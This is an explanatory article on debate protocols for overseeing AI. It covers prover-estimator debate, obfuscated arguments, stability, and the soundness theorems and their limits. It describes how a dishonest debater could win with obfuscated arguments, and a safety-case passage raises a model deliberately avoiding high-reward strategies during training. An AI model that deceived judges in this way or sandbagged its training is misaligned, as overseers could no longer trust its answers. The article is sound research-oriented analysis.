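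The debaters have to be precise too. In the proof for K = 1, the honest A states each percentage to within a twelfth of a percentage point. In an argument of a million steps, A does this by drawing about 80 million simulated human answers per step. A real model might be able to state the percentage directly, but it would have to be that accurate on any question the argument raises. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate what AI systems can do.

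More samples don't correct mistakes that people share. If 80% of people would wrongly accept a flawed study, the protocol treats 80% as the right figure. It reproduces the result that unlimited human checking would give, including its errors, so a dishonest debater can look for steps that people tend to misjudge. The slides for Brown-Cohen and colleagues' ICML talk list both this kind of bias and obfuscated arguments as future work.

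### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* addresses a separate question, how many bits the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and four co-authors define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that always allows a correct verdict. They prove that for inputs of n bits, the problems where this number grows no faster than log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. These are the problems that can be solved in polynomial space with a hint of polynomial length, which can depend on the input's length but not its content.

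Their method applies the same trick to the judge's own work. In any debate, the judge computes a verdict from the transcript in some number of operations, m. If A writes out those operations too and B points to a wrong one, the judge has to read only log₂ m + 3 bits.

The judge can't do much better. If a judge reads q bits, choosing each one based on the earlier ones, there are fewer than 2^q positions it could possibly read. So if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read at least 20 bits. Letting the judge choose positions at random lowers this bound by at most about three bits.

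According to the paper, a million-bit input needs "only around 20 queries", however hard the problem is. But that is the minimum, and the number the paper's method gives depends on the length of the judge's computation. If that computation takes n² operations, the judge reads 43 bits, which is still very few. It may be hard to prove that more is ever necessary, because showing that some problem in NP needs log₂ n + 6 bits would improve on the best known lower bounds for circuit size, which is a long-standing open problem.

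The result reduces the judge's work but leaves the performance limit unchanged. The paper lists debaters with limited computation as an open problem. Writing out the judge's computation takes little extra work, so the saving should also hold for such debaters, but only in debates that the honest side could already win. The count of the judge's work also assumes that the debaters can write down the judge's rules as a computation. A person's opinion doesn't fit this assumption, and the paper leaves open how questions about human values would change the total.

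### The price of writing everything down

Efficiency in these theorems is relative to T, the length of the argument that people can judge, but a model may reach the answer in far fewer steps. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates the extra work with an example from software. An AI submits a large change to a program, and a second AI reviews it. In a recursive debate, the reviewer might claim that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one call to a library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version of the library. A person can check the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

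An author who has to write everything out in advance must document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. If the change has 500 lines, each line rests on 20 facts, and each of those rests on 20 more, the full documentation has 210,500 entries, compared with 540 in the recursive debate. With more levels, the documentation soon becomes too long for any system to produce.

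A model that can't produce the full argument can't win with a correct answer, so training gives it no reason to give that answer. This is a failure of completeness rather than soundness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether an intermediate design could give the honest debater an efficient strategy without requiring it to write out the whole argument.

Simply returning to recursion lets A obfuscate again by using steps that neither debater can settle. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving explored a way for B to expose this. In the factoring example, A claims to know that none of the ranges contains a factor. B multiplies two primes of its own choosing and asks a fresh copy of A, which hasn't seen the debate, which range contains a factor of the product. B knows the answer but A can't work it out, so A's claim that it can answer such questions fails.

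However, B can't always create a question with a hidden answer. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a puzzle solved by finding an input that makes a scrambling function produce a particular kind of output. Nobody knows an efficient way to generate such a puzzle together with its solution and still have it look like a typical one. A reader pointed out that the copy of A could say that it doesn't know. The reply was that this would count against A only if B's question was as hard as the ones in the debate, and that Brown-Cohen and Irving didn't know how to define that similarity precisely enough to make the protocol work.

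## How does prover-estimator debate stop a dishonest argument from winning?

Prover-estimator debate returns to recursion, so no debater has to write out a whole argument in advance. One debater, the prover, answers the question, splits claims into subclaims and chooses which subclaim to pursue. Its opponent, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true, whereas in earlier recursive protocols the opponent had to pick the subclaim that contained the flaw. The prover earns a reward by showing that the estimates are wrong, which it can't do reliably if it doesn't know where the flaw in its argument is.

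In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare an obfuscated argument to a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer can't say exactly where they are, and whoever wrote it probably can't either. The reviewer could still give a fair estimate of how likely each part is to be faulty.

### One debate, round by round

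With q subclaims in each split, a debate goes like this:

1. The prover answers the question with "yes" or "no". The estimator gives the probability that the correct answer is "yes". A random draw with that probability produces a "yes" or a "no", and the prover gets a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into q subclaims.
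3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. These can depend on each other, as in "if the first is true, the second has a 75% chance".
4. A random draw with these probabilities makes each subclaim true or false. A fixed rule, such as "all of them must be true" or "most of them must be true", turns the results into a verdict on the current claim. The prover gains or loses depending on that verdict.
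5. The prover picks one subclaim. It becomes the current claim, keeps the probability the estimator gave it, and steps 2 to 4 start again.
6. After the last split, a person judges the remaining claim, and this judgment replaces the random draw.

In steps 4 and 6, the prover gains w × s × (v − p) and the estimator loses the same amount. The weight w depends on the round. The sign s is +1 if the prover's answer was "too low", −1 if it was "too high" and 0 if it was "about right". The value v is 1 if the verdict is "true" and 0 if it is "false", and p is the estimator's probability for the current claim.

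Suppose the estimator gives a bridge a 70% chance of being safe, and the prover calls this too high. The prover splits the claim into two subclaims, that the wind load stays within its limit and that the bridge is safe if it does. The estimator gives the first 80% and the second 75%, which together imply a 60% chance of safety. The draw therefore comes out "false" 40% of the time, when the prover gains 0.7 times the weight, and "true" 60% of the time, when it loses 0.3 times the weight. Its average gain is the gap between 70% and 60%, or 0.1, times the weight. If the prover had said "too low", it would have lost the same amount on average.

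Each round therefore checks whether the estimator's successive estimates agree. If the estimator had given subclaim probabilities that also implied 70%, the prover would have gained nothing on average, whichever direction it had named. The prover has to name the direction before it sees the new estimates, so it can't choose the direction to fit them.

An estimator could pass all these checks with estimates that agree with each other but not with the facts. The last round prevents this by comparing the final estimate with a person's judgment. In that round the prover also supplies the piece of evidence that the claim refers to. It must do this without seeing the debate, so it can't adapt the evidence to the branch the debate has reached.

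In the July 2026 version of the protocol, the weight grows by a factor of ρ from each stage to the next, where ρ is the stability bound. This lets an honest prover win back later whatever a lying estimator costs it early on. With ρ = 4 and three splits, the weights are:

| Stage | What the protocol compares | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The prover's answer and the estimator's first estimate | 1/256 |
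| First split | The first estimate and what the subclaim estimates imply | 1/64 |
| Second split | The estimate for the chosen subclaim and what the next estimates imply | 1/16 |
| Third split | The same, one level further down | 1/4 |
| Human judgment | The last estimate and the person's verdict | 1 |

### Ten subclaims and one hidden flaw

Suppose the prover defends a false answer with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the answer to be right. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Both know the answer is wrong, so the estimator gives it a 0% chance of being right, and the prover gets nothing from the first draw.

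The estimator now gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. If it treated the ten subclaims as independent, the chance that all ten were true would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. This would contradict its first estimate of 0%, and a prover that had called that estimate too low would receive the difference as its reward. The estimator avoids this by making each subclaim's probability depend on whether the earlier ones are true. The first subclaim has a 9 in 10 chance of being true. If it is true, the second has an 8 in 9 chance, and so on, until the tenth has no chance of being true if the other nine are. The product is zero, which agrees with the first estimate, even though each subclaim on its own still has a 90% chance of being true.

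The prover picks one subclaim without knowing whether it is the false one. Nine times out of ten it picks a true one, so the 90% estimate is off by only ten percentage points.

The prover then obfuscates again by splitting this subclaim into ten smaller ones, one of which is false if the subclaim is false. The estimator gives a 90% chance that all ten are true and a 1% chance to each being the false one. This matches its earlier estimate of 90% for the subclaim, so the prover again gains nothing on average. Whichever smaller claim the prover picks is true 99 times out of 100, and in those cases the estimator's 99% is off by one percentage point.

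If a person now judges that claim, the prover's reward in the last round is:

| Person's verdict | How often | Prover said "too low" | Prover said "too high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 99% | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| False | 1% | −0.99 | +0.99 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 |

The rare large loss cancels the usual gain of 0.01. Under the older rules, the opponent had to pick the flawed subclaim. They would have found it in one debate out of 100, and the dishonest debater would have won the other 99.

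Barnes and Christiano also used probabilities, but in their structured rounds the honest debater had to steer the debate toward the flaw. In prover-estimator debate the estimator doesn't steer, so it doesn't need to know where the flaw is.

### When the prover has a hunch

The estimator was safe in this example because neither debater had any idea where the flaw was. Now suppose that, in arguments about bridges, the false subclaim is the one about the foundations 30% of the time, and the prover has noticed. If the estimator still gives that subclaim a 90% chance of being true, the prover can pick it every time and say the estimate is too high. The subclaim is true only 70% of the time, so the prover gains 0.2 on average in a last-round judgment.

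To prevent this, the estimator has to account for every pattern that the prover could use. Its probabilities must meet a condition called indistinguishability, which doesn't require it to know the truth. The condition is defined using tests that take a question, a set of true-or-false answers to its subclaims, and the estimator's probabilities, and return a score between −1 and 1. The probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth, to within δ, if every test in a given class has nearly the same average score over many questions, differing by less than δ, whether it is given the true answers or answers drawn from the estimator's probabilities. In the proof, the class includes tests that run the prover itself a limited number of times.

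One such test returns 1 if the subclaim about the foundations is true and 0 if it isn't. Its average score is 0.7 on the true answers and 0.9 on answers drawn from the careless estimator's probabilities. The prover's reward is the difference, 0.2. An estimator that gives the foundations a 30% chance of being false removes this difference without knowing anything more about any particular bridge.

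The same goes for the RSA-2048 argument. If the prover's best guess at which range contains the smaller prime factor is right half the time, the prover can't tell that an estimator giving each range a 50% probability is any worse than one that knows the factors.

### An estimator that exists but that nobody can build this way

The proof that a suitable estimator exists describes a way to construct it:

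1. Start with estimates that treat every combination of answers to the subclaims as equally likely. With ten subclaims there are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations.
2. Look for a test on which the estimates and the true answers get average scores that differ by at least δ.
3. If there is such a test, shift the estimates in the direction that reduces the difference, and return to step 2.
4. If there isn't one, stop.

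This is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method for improving predictions in small steps while somebody else chooses which error to correct next. A known bound on the method's total error limits the number of corrections to a constant times 2^q/δ². With ten subclaims and δ = 0.05, that is about 400,000 corrections, ignoring the constant. The finished estimator is in effect the list of these corrections. When it gets a new question, it applies them in order and runs each correction's test.

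But nobody can run the construction, because step 2 requires knowing the true answers to the subclaims, averaged over all the questions, to see whether a test gives different scores. Finding those answers could take exponential work, and if we had them, we wouldn't need a debate. The proof uses them only to show that the corrections must end after a limited number of steps. It shows that an estimator of limited size exists, but not that training will find it.

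Brown-Cohen and Irving write that the estimator can "efficiently produce probabilities" that the prover can't tell from the truth. "Efficiently" here describes how much work the finished estimator does, not how hard it is to find. In the comments on their post, Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute asked Barnes whether this was why she doubted the protocol, since the existence of a small estimator might be too weak a guarantee to matter in practice. She replied that she had always thought of obfuscated arguments as a problem of completeness.

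During training, the estimator learns only from its rewards. The protocol's designers recommend updating it several times for each update of the prover, so that the prover always learns against an estimator that is close to its best response. If the estimator falls behind, the prover earns rewards for exploiting the estimator's mistakes, and training reinforces the prover's behavior whether or not it was honest.

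Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline how a company might argue that an AI system trained by debate is safe. In their outline, the company must also support the separate claim that training reached the equilibrium, where each debater plays close to its best strategy. One danger is that a model deliberately avoids strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces them. They suggest testing for this by freezing the prover and training the estimator further. If the prover's reward doesn't drop much, they would count this as evidence that the prover hadn't been avoiding better strategies. They have several such ideas but don't yet know how to get a robust guarantee. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report that small language models trained on the protocol did not reach the equilibrium.

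### The soundness theorem

The theorem applies to every strategy the prover might use, however dishonest. For any η greater than zero, there is an estimator of size O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²) that keeps the prover's reward below this limit:

average reward < (share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| q | Number of subclaims in each split |
| n | Length in bits of the question and of each subclaim |
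| d | Number of splits between the question and the claim that a person judges |
| η | Extra reward that the prover might still get without deserving it |
| ρ | Stability bound, which sets the weights of the rounds |
| O(…) | Leaves out a constant factor |

The estimator's size is the number of elementary operations it performs, counting each run of the prover as one operation. A more capable prover therefore doesn't by itself make the theorem's estimator larger relative to the prover.

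The proof treats the prover's reward in each round as a test of the estimates. By indistinguishability, replacing the random draws with the true answers to the subclaims would change the prover's average reward by less than δ. Given the true answers, the rule for combining subclaims returns the right verdict, so the prover would be betting on whether the truth lies above or below the previous round's estimate. That bet is a test of the previous round's estimates, so its average reward is also less than δ. Each round therefore earns the prover less than 2δ on average. Over d rounds this adds up to about 2dδ, so δ has to be about η/2d. The number of corrections grows with 1/δ², which produces the d²/η² in the estimator's size.

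The prover's remaining reward is the one it gets at the start for agreeing with the estimator's first estimate. If that estimate is indistinguishable from the truth, the prover gets this reward about as often as it answers correctly.

An honest prover with a sufficiently stable argument receives a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/256 with ρ = 4 and three splits (d = 3). A prover that is wrong on 10% of questions can receive at most 0.9/256 + η, so honesty is guaranteed a higher reward only if η is below 0.1/256, about 0.0004.

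If both debaters are close enough to the equilibrium and η is small enough, the prover is wrong on less than a 5ε fraction of the questions. Here ε is an upper bound on the share of questions for which the prover can't solve all the subclaims of a suitable argument, and also on the share for which that argument isn't stable. If ε is 1%, the prover answers more than 95% of the questions correctly.

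Even if a dishonest prover uses the most unstable argument it can find, with subclaims that nobody can settle, a suitable estimator still limits the prover's reward. Stability does affect whether correct answers win.

### How large is the estimator?

The factor 2^(3q) is three factors of 2^q multiplied together, where 2^q is the number of possible combinations of answers. The first arises because the number of corrections grows with 2^q, the second because each correction involves a figure for every combination, and the third from writing out the whole distribution.

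| Subclaims per split (q) | 2^(3q) | q·2^(3q) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 128 |
| 3 | 512 | 1,536 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 163,840 |
| 10 | 1,073,741,824 | about 10.7 billion |

The theorem is therefore useful only if each split has few subclaims. In the ten-way split above, the estimator needed only a simple formula because the flaw was equally likely to be in any of the subclaims. For arbitrary patterns, the general bound starts in the billions, before multiplying by n, d² and 1/η².

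The last of these can be the worst. With ρ = 4 and three splits, η is 0.0004 and 1/η² is about 6 million. For five subclaims per split and questions 1,000 bits long, the formula gives roughly 10^16 operations, ignoring the constant. The whole argument tree has only 125 leaves, so in this case having people check every leaf would take far less work.

The tree has q^d leaves, while the bound on the estimator's work grows roughly like ρ^(2d), because η has to shrink in proportion to 1/ρ^(d+1). For very deep trees, the estimator is therefore guaranteed to take less work than evaluating the whole tree only if ρ² is less than q. For example, suppose each claim follows if a majority of its five subclaims are true, and all five are true. Then ρ is 5/3, and each extra level multiplies the size of the tree by 5 and the estimator's bound by only about 2.8. With ρ = 4 and q = 5, the bound grows faster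 than the tree.

These figures are upper bounds from one proof, so a smaller estimator may do just as well. The protocol's designers leave open whether there is a lower bound on the estimator's size when ρ stays constant.

### What an average leaves out

These guarantees are all averages over a collection of questions, so the estimator can pass every test while being badly wrong on a few questions. Because test scores lie between −1 and 1, a share s of the questions can change the difference between two average scores by at most 2s. With five splits and η = 0.01, δ is about 0.0009, so the estimator could be completely wrong on one question in 2,500 without failing any test.

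The prover's remaining wrong answers could also be concentrated on one subject. An AI research assistant that is right on 99.9% of questions might be wrong whenever somebody asks whether its own code is safe. Its average accuracy would be the same if the errors were scattered at random. The average also applies only to the mix of questions used in training, and users may ask a different mix.

We also can't learn much about an answer from the result of one debate. In the example with ten subclaims, a dishonest prover that says "too low" ends with a small gain 99 times out of 100. Its disadvantage appears only in the average over many debates. That average is enough to steer training, but not to check whether a particular bridge is safe.

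Buhl and colleagues therefore rely on a limit on the share of wrong answers only where a few mistakes do little damage and training continues during use. Their example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The same limit would not be enough for a system that could cause a disaster with one action.

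### The estimator has to know what the prover knows

A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. In the example with ten subclaims, say the prover planted the flaw in the seventh, and the estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks the seventh and says the estimate is too high. If a person judges that subclaim next, the prover gains 0.9. With ρ = 4 and a single split, the reward for a correct first answer is 1/16, so the prover gets about 14 times as much for lying and then exposing the lie as for answering correctly.

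Irving replied that the protocol assumes two debaters with the same knowledge and similar computing power, such as two copies of one model. He thought a prover shouldn't be able to hide anything from a similar estimator that can see the prover's context or its reasoning. He wrote that this fails if the prover is a stronger or very different model. The theorem builds in the assumption by letting the estimator run the prover, so the estimator could see, for instance, which subclaim the prover would choose.

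Charlie Steiner, another reader, asked about mistakes that people make systematically. Suppose people tend to reject claims that sound gloomy and accept claims that sound cheerful. The prover writes the subclaims, so it can word them so that people will misjudge them. The estimator then loses whether it contradicts the person in the last round or its own earlier estimates. Irving accepted that this is a big issue, which prover-estimator debate shares with doubly-efficient debate. He hoped that some protocols could be made robust to certain classes of error.

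### A guarantee for each question

Another limit is that the theorem fixes the prover's strategy before choosing an estimator that keeps the prover's reward low, so a different prover may need a different estimator. Similarly, each move in rock-paper-scissors can be beaten, but no single move beats all three. Li and colleagues note that the estimator's winning strategy may depend on the prover's in a complicated way, so training has to keep adjusting one to the other.

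The designers of prover-estimator debate thought a guarantee based on averages was probably unavoidable. In October 2026 Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, published a protocol for the same class of stable problems without that limitation. The first debater splits the claim into subclaims and states whether each is true or false. If the second debater shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers, the first debater loses at once. Otherwise the second debater picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the rule for combining subclaims, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

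One example is a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. The first debater lists two-thirds of the papers as supporting it. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so at least one-sixth of all the papers are wrongly listed. By picking a paper at random from the list, the second debater will therefore find a wrongly listed one at least a quarter of the time, without knowing anything about individual papers.

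In general, the random choice selects a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ in each round, so after d rounds the debate reaches a false answer that a person can reject with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is at least one debate in 1,024, and about 4,700 debates would expose a wrong answer with 99% probability. By comparison, if each split has 99 subclaims, the full tree has about 9.5 billion leaves. The guarantee holds for each question separately and against every strategy of the first debater, and the second debater can follow the same instructions every time.

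## Which correct answers does prover-estimator debate still reject?

Prover-estimator debate and the protocol of Li and colleagues both reliably reward a correct answer only if the debater defending it has a stable argument. When a correct answer lacks one in prover-estimator debate, the estimator finds a way to cast doubt on it using little compute. The prover then gets less reward than the protocol is designed to give for correct answers, so training gives it little reason to answer that way again, even though no judge has rejected the answer.

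### Casting doubt on a true claim

Suppose the prover defends a correct answer with ten subclaims. All ten are true, and the answer follows only if they all are. A dishonest estimator gives the answer a 0% chance of being right. It then claims that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. These estimates are consistent, because each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true and there is no chance that all ten are. The prover correctly says that the 0% estimate is too low, but it gains nothing in this round because the random draw always comes out "false".

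When an argument really does contain one hidden flaw, an honest estimator gives exactly the same numbers, and this stops a dishonest prover from winning. Here, a dishonest estimator uses them to hide its error. It is off by 100 percentage points on the answer but by only ten on each subclaim. If it repeats the trick, it is off by one point on each subclaim after two splits and by a tenth of a point after three.

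Stability limits how quickly such a lie can shrink. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* defines it for a single split of a claim into subclaims. Suppose the estimator's probability for each subclaim, taken on its own, differs from the true answer by at most e. The split is ρ-stable if the chance of a wrong verdict on the main claim is then at most ρ × e, whatever correlations the estimator assumes among the subclaims. If ρ is 4, an estimator that is off by 100 percentage points on the main claim must be off by at least 25 points on some subclaim, or its estimates contradict each other.

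The protocol's designers consider this a natural requirement when people's judgments are imprecise. Similarly, scientists who combine the results of many studies often drop one at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

### Why the stakes grow by a factor of ρ

The completeness theorem covers questions where the prover can answer every subclaim in its own argument and every split is ρ-stable. With d splits, an honest prover then receives an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, even one with unlimited computation. For ρ = 4 and three splits, this lower bound is 1/256.

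The honest prover calls an estimate too low if the claim is true and too high if it is false. It then continues with the subclaim whose estimate is furthest from the truth.

If the estimator gives a correct answer a 0% chance, the prover loses its opening reward of 1/256. The estimator can return to the truth in any later round, and the prover then collects the remaining error times that round's weight. The next table shows the case where the estimator shrinks its error as fast as stability allows.

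| Where the estimator's lie ends | Remaining error | Weight | Prover's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 1 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Second split | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| Third split | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| Human judgment | 1/64 | 1 | 1/64 |

Each split shrinks the error by at most a factor of four, and the weight grows by a factor of four, so the estimator's penalty for the lie is at least 1/64, whichever round it ends in. That is four times what the estimator gained at the start. If every round had the same weight, prolonging the lie to the last round could cut the penalty by a factor of 64.

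In general, an estimator whose first estimate is off by e is worse off by at least e × (1/ρ^d − 1/ρ^(d+1)) than if it had been honest. Its best strategy is therefore to be honest, which leaves the prover with 1/ρ^(d+1).

With a less stable argument, the estimator gains more from the lie than it loses. In the chain of ten subclaims, the error shrinks by a factor of ten per split. If the weights still grow by a factor of four, the estimator loses 1/1,000 from the lie and gains 1/256. Training rewards the estimator for keeping the prover's reward low, so it learns to underestimate the probability of true subclaims.

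Developers could restore the guarantee by setting ρ to 10, but then an honest prover can count on only 1/10,000. The arguments the protocol accepts therefore depend on the value of ρ that developers choose. A higher value admits more arguments but makes the difference in reward between right and wrong answers smaller and harder to learn from.

### What the 5ε guarantee allows

The proof reaches the 5ε limit on the share of wrong answers by adding up three allowances:

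- 2ε for questions that fail a condition, half of it for subclaims the prover can't answer and half for unstable arguments.
- ε for reward that the prover may still get without deserving it. This requires η, the slack in the soundness theorem, to be ε/ρ^(d+1).
- 2ε for imperfect training. Each debater's average reward has to be within ε/ρ^(d+1) of the best it could get.

With ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and three splits, ε/ρ^(d+1) is about 0.00004, while the last round alone can be worth up to 1. Training would have to pick up very small differences in a noisy reward.

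Better training can reduce the last two allowances but not the first. If 20% of the questions in the training mix have no stable argument, the proof allows the prover to get that many wrong, even with perfect training.

### Two-thirds of the papers, or barely half

Suppose a claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it, and 66 of the 99 papers do. To change the verdict to "false", the estimator needs at least 17 of those 66 to be counted as not supporting the claim, which leaves 49.

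If the estimator is off by at most e on each paper, then on average at most 66e of the 66 supporting papers come out wrong. The chance that 17 or more come out wrong is at most 66e/17, because otherwise the average would exceed 66e, so the chance of a wrong verdict is at most about 3.9e. The estimator can reach this limit by picking 17 of the 66 papers at random and doubting them all together. With more papers, the ratio approaches (2/3)/(1/6) = 4, so ρ is about 4 whether the subject has 99 papers or 99,000.

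Now suppose only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. The correct answer is still "yes", but a single paper can reverse it. The estimator can say that exactly one of the 50 is wrong and be off by only two percentage points on each, so ρ is 50. Li and colleagues regard such arguments as suspect when each step depends on fuzzy human judgment. This seems reasonable for a vote among papers, since few people would rely on a 50–49 result.

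### A chain in which every step must hold

Many arguments need all of their steps. Suppose a claim is split into q subclaims, all true, and follows only if every one of them is true. The estimator is again off by at most e on each. The verdict is wrong if any subclaim comes out false, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is at most q × e.

The estimator can reach this limit by claiming that at most one subclaim is false and that each has a probability e of being that one. The probability of a wrong verdict is then the sum of these probabilities, q × e, as long as q × e is no more than 1. The smallest ρ that satisfies the definition is therefore q.

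The honest prover's guaranteed reward for such a chain is 1/q^(d+1). A useful training signal takes on the order of ρ^d debates. Here ρ = q, so that is q^d, the number of leaves in the argument tree. An opponent who picks subclaims at random needs about as many debates, so prover-estimator debate has no advantage over random search on long conjunctive arguments.

This limitation affects claims that everything is in order more than claims that something is wrong. If one of the ten steps is false and the prover knows which, the correct answer is that the chain fails. The estimator can hide the false step only by giving it a high probability, so ρ is 1, the lowest possible value. Similarly, a prover that has found a security hole in a program can easily defend its answer, while one that correctly says there is no hole may have to show that every line is safe.

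A correct answer with an unstable argument may also have a stable one. In the large code change example, the prover could supply overlapping tests, so that the estimator can doubt any one of them without changing the conclusion. The theorem requires only one stable argument, and training should lead the prover to use it.

### A thousand debates or a billion

The saving can be very large when a stable argument exists. If a tree has eight subclaims per split and ten levels of splits, giving 8^10 leaves, and all the subclaims are true, the saving depends on how many of the eight must be true for the claim above them to follow.

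| Subclaims that must be true | ρ | ρ^10 | Leaves (8^10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least five of eight | 2 | 1,024 | 1,073,741,824 |
| At least seven of eight | 4 | 1,048,576 | 1,073,741,824 |
| All eight | 8 | 1,073,741,824 | 1,073,741,824 |

These figures are rough counts of debates. The estimator also has to work out its probabilities in each debate. With η = ε/ρ^(d+1), which the equilibrium result needs, the soundness theorem's bound on that work becomes

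q · 2^(3q) · n · d² · ρ^(2d+2) / ε²

For the most favourable row, with ε = 1% and questions 1,000 bits long (n = 1,000), the bound is about 6 × 10^23 operations, some of which are full runs of the prover. That is about 500 trillion times the number of leaves. Each extra split multiplies the number of leaves by eight and the bound by a little over four, so the bound becomes smaller than the number of leaves at 65 splits, when both are above 10^58.

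The formula leaves out a constant factor, which could make the true bound larger. The bound may also be very loose, because a trained model might give good estimates without following the proof's construction. So the theorem doesn't show whether the estimator's work is feasible at this scale.

The protocol of Li and colleagues avoids this problem because its second debater only has to calculate which subclaims matter most. They also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can use far fewer than ρ^d human judgments. This holds even for a checker who can see the whole argument tree, question the first debater freely, and request a human judgment on any leaf. If every leaf is a different question, that checker needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d judgments to be right 90% of the time. For the tree above, that is 819 judgments if ρ is 2 and about 859 million if ρ is 8.

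This count includes the judgments that an honest opponent predicts for itself, so it limits the debaters' computation as well as people's time. Doubly-efficient debate can work with one real human judgment, but its debaters must still work through every leaf.

Chen and colleagues have a protocol for the special case where a low-degree polynomial can represent the judge's answers, but human judgments are no more likely to have this algebraic structure than the one used to prove IP = PSPACE.

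### The error in the first version

The definition of stability above dates from July 2026. The first version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, from June 2025, had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error and are now co-authors.

The first version limited errors in each subclaim's conditional probability, meaning its probability given the answers to earlier subclaims. The corrected version limits errors in each subclaim's marginal probability, meaning its probability on its own.

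Suppose the estimator's probability for each of the 66 supporting papers can be off by at most ten points, whatever happened with the earlier papers. It can then expect to make about seven papers come out wrong, and the chance of reaching the 17 needed to change the majority verdict is less than one in a thousand. But if the ten-point limit applies only to each paper on its own, the estimator can claim a 39% chance that 17 papers are wrong together and a 61% chance that none are. The verdict is then wrong 39% of the time.

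| | June 2025 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities whose errors stability limits | Conditional | Marginal |
| Possible values of ρ | Below 1 | 1 or more |
| Reward guaranteed to an honest prover | (1 − ε)/n | 1/ρ^(d+1) |
| Factor in the estimator's size that grows fastest with q | 2^(2q) | 2^(3q) |
| Wrong answers at equilibrium | Below 4ε | Below 5ε |

After the correction, the soundness result still holds with a slightly larger estimator. The correction mainly affected the protocol's guarantee for correct answers, since only that part of the theory needs stability. The new definition allows chains, which the old one ruled out, but with a penalty that grows with their length.

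### Making a fragile argument more stable

Where part of an argument is mathematical, the prover could prove that part in Lean and debate only the rest. A computer checks every step of a Lean proof, so the estimator could not cast doubt on it. Suppose the case for a bridge has a calculation with 5,000 steps and five facts about loads and materials. After the Lean proof, only the five facts are left to debate. All five must hold, so ρ is 5 for that split. If each fact then has three levels of overlapping evidence below it with ρ = 2, the whole argument requires on the order of 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 40 debates.

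Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the claim about the bridge. Lean also helps only with arguments that contain a lot of mathematics. A radiologist's argument that a shadow is harmless, for example, has few steps a computer could check.

The 2025 version offered a more general remedy, based on John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. The remedy replaces each human judgment with a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that enough independent evidence always makes a stable version of the argument possible, though that proof used the old definition.

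Under the corrected definition, extra evidence for each step doesn't keep a chain of steps from being rejected. Suppose each of ten steps has 101 pieces of evidence. The estimator can pick one step at random and doubt 51 of its pieces together, so ρ is about 20 for the whole argument. Evidence that supports the conclusion directly does help. For example, if five witnesses each saw the same event, all five are right, and a majority is enough, ρ is only 5/3.

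The judge also has to know that the evidence is independent. If three studies use the same faulty dataset, a vote among them looks stable but can be wrong. Asking people about each study separately can't reveal whether the studies' errors are related. According to the first version, if they are, the remedy would threaten safety too, because the debate would reach a correct verdict on the vote but a wrong one on the original question.

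### Does this solve the problem of obfuscated arguments?

In the comments on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praised the technical work but said the result shouldn't substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split claims recursively. She called the paper's title "a bit misleading". When Pfau asked why, she replied that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post. In that post, she had asked how to tell a certain class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones. She had not denied that a judge could achieve soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

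Pfau thought most people who know about obfuscated arguments had also seen them as a threat to soundness, so the result should significantly change their views. This fits how the problem arose, in physics debates that were alarming because dishonest debaters could win them. But Barnes is right about her examples. In the RSA-2048 example, the honest debater's proof that the number is composite is a chain of steps, and under the corrected definition the protocol saves nothing on chains.

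One of Barnes's two hopes was that obfuscation seldom matters in practice. Her method for building obfuscated arguments might not work for every claim, given what debaters usually know. There may also usually be a stable and fairly short honest argument, and she thought the honest debaters in her own experiments could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She found it easy to think of exceptions, such as a model that learns to translate a language without seeing any example translations, but they may be rare.

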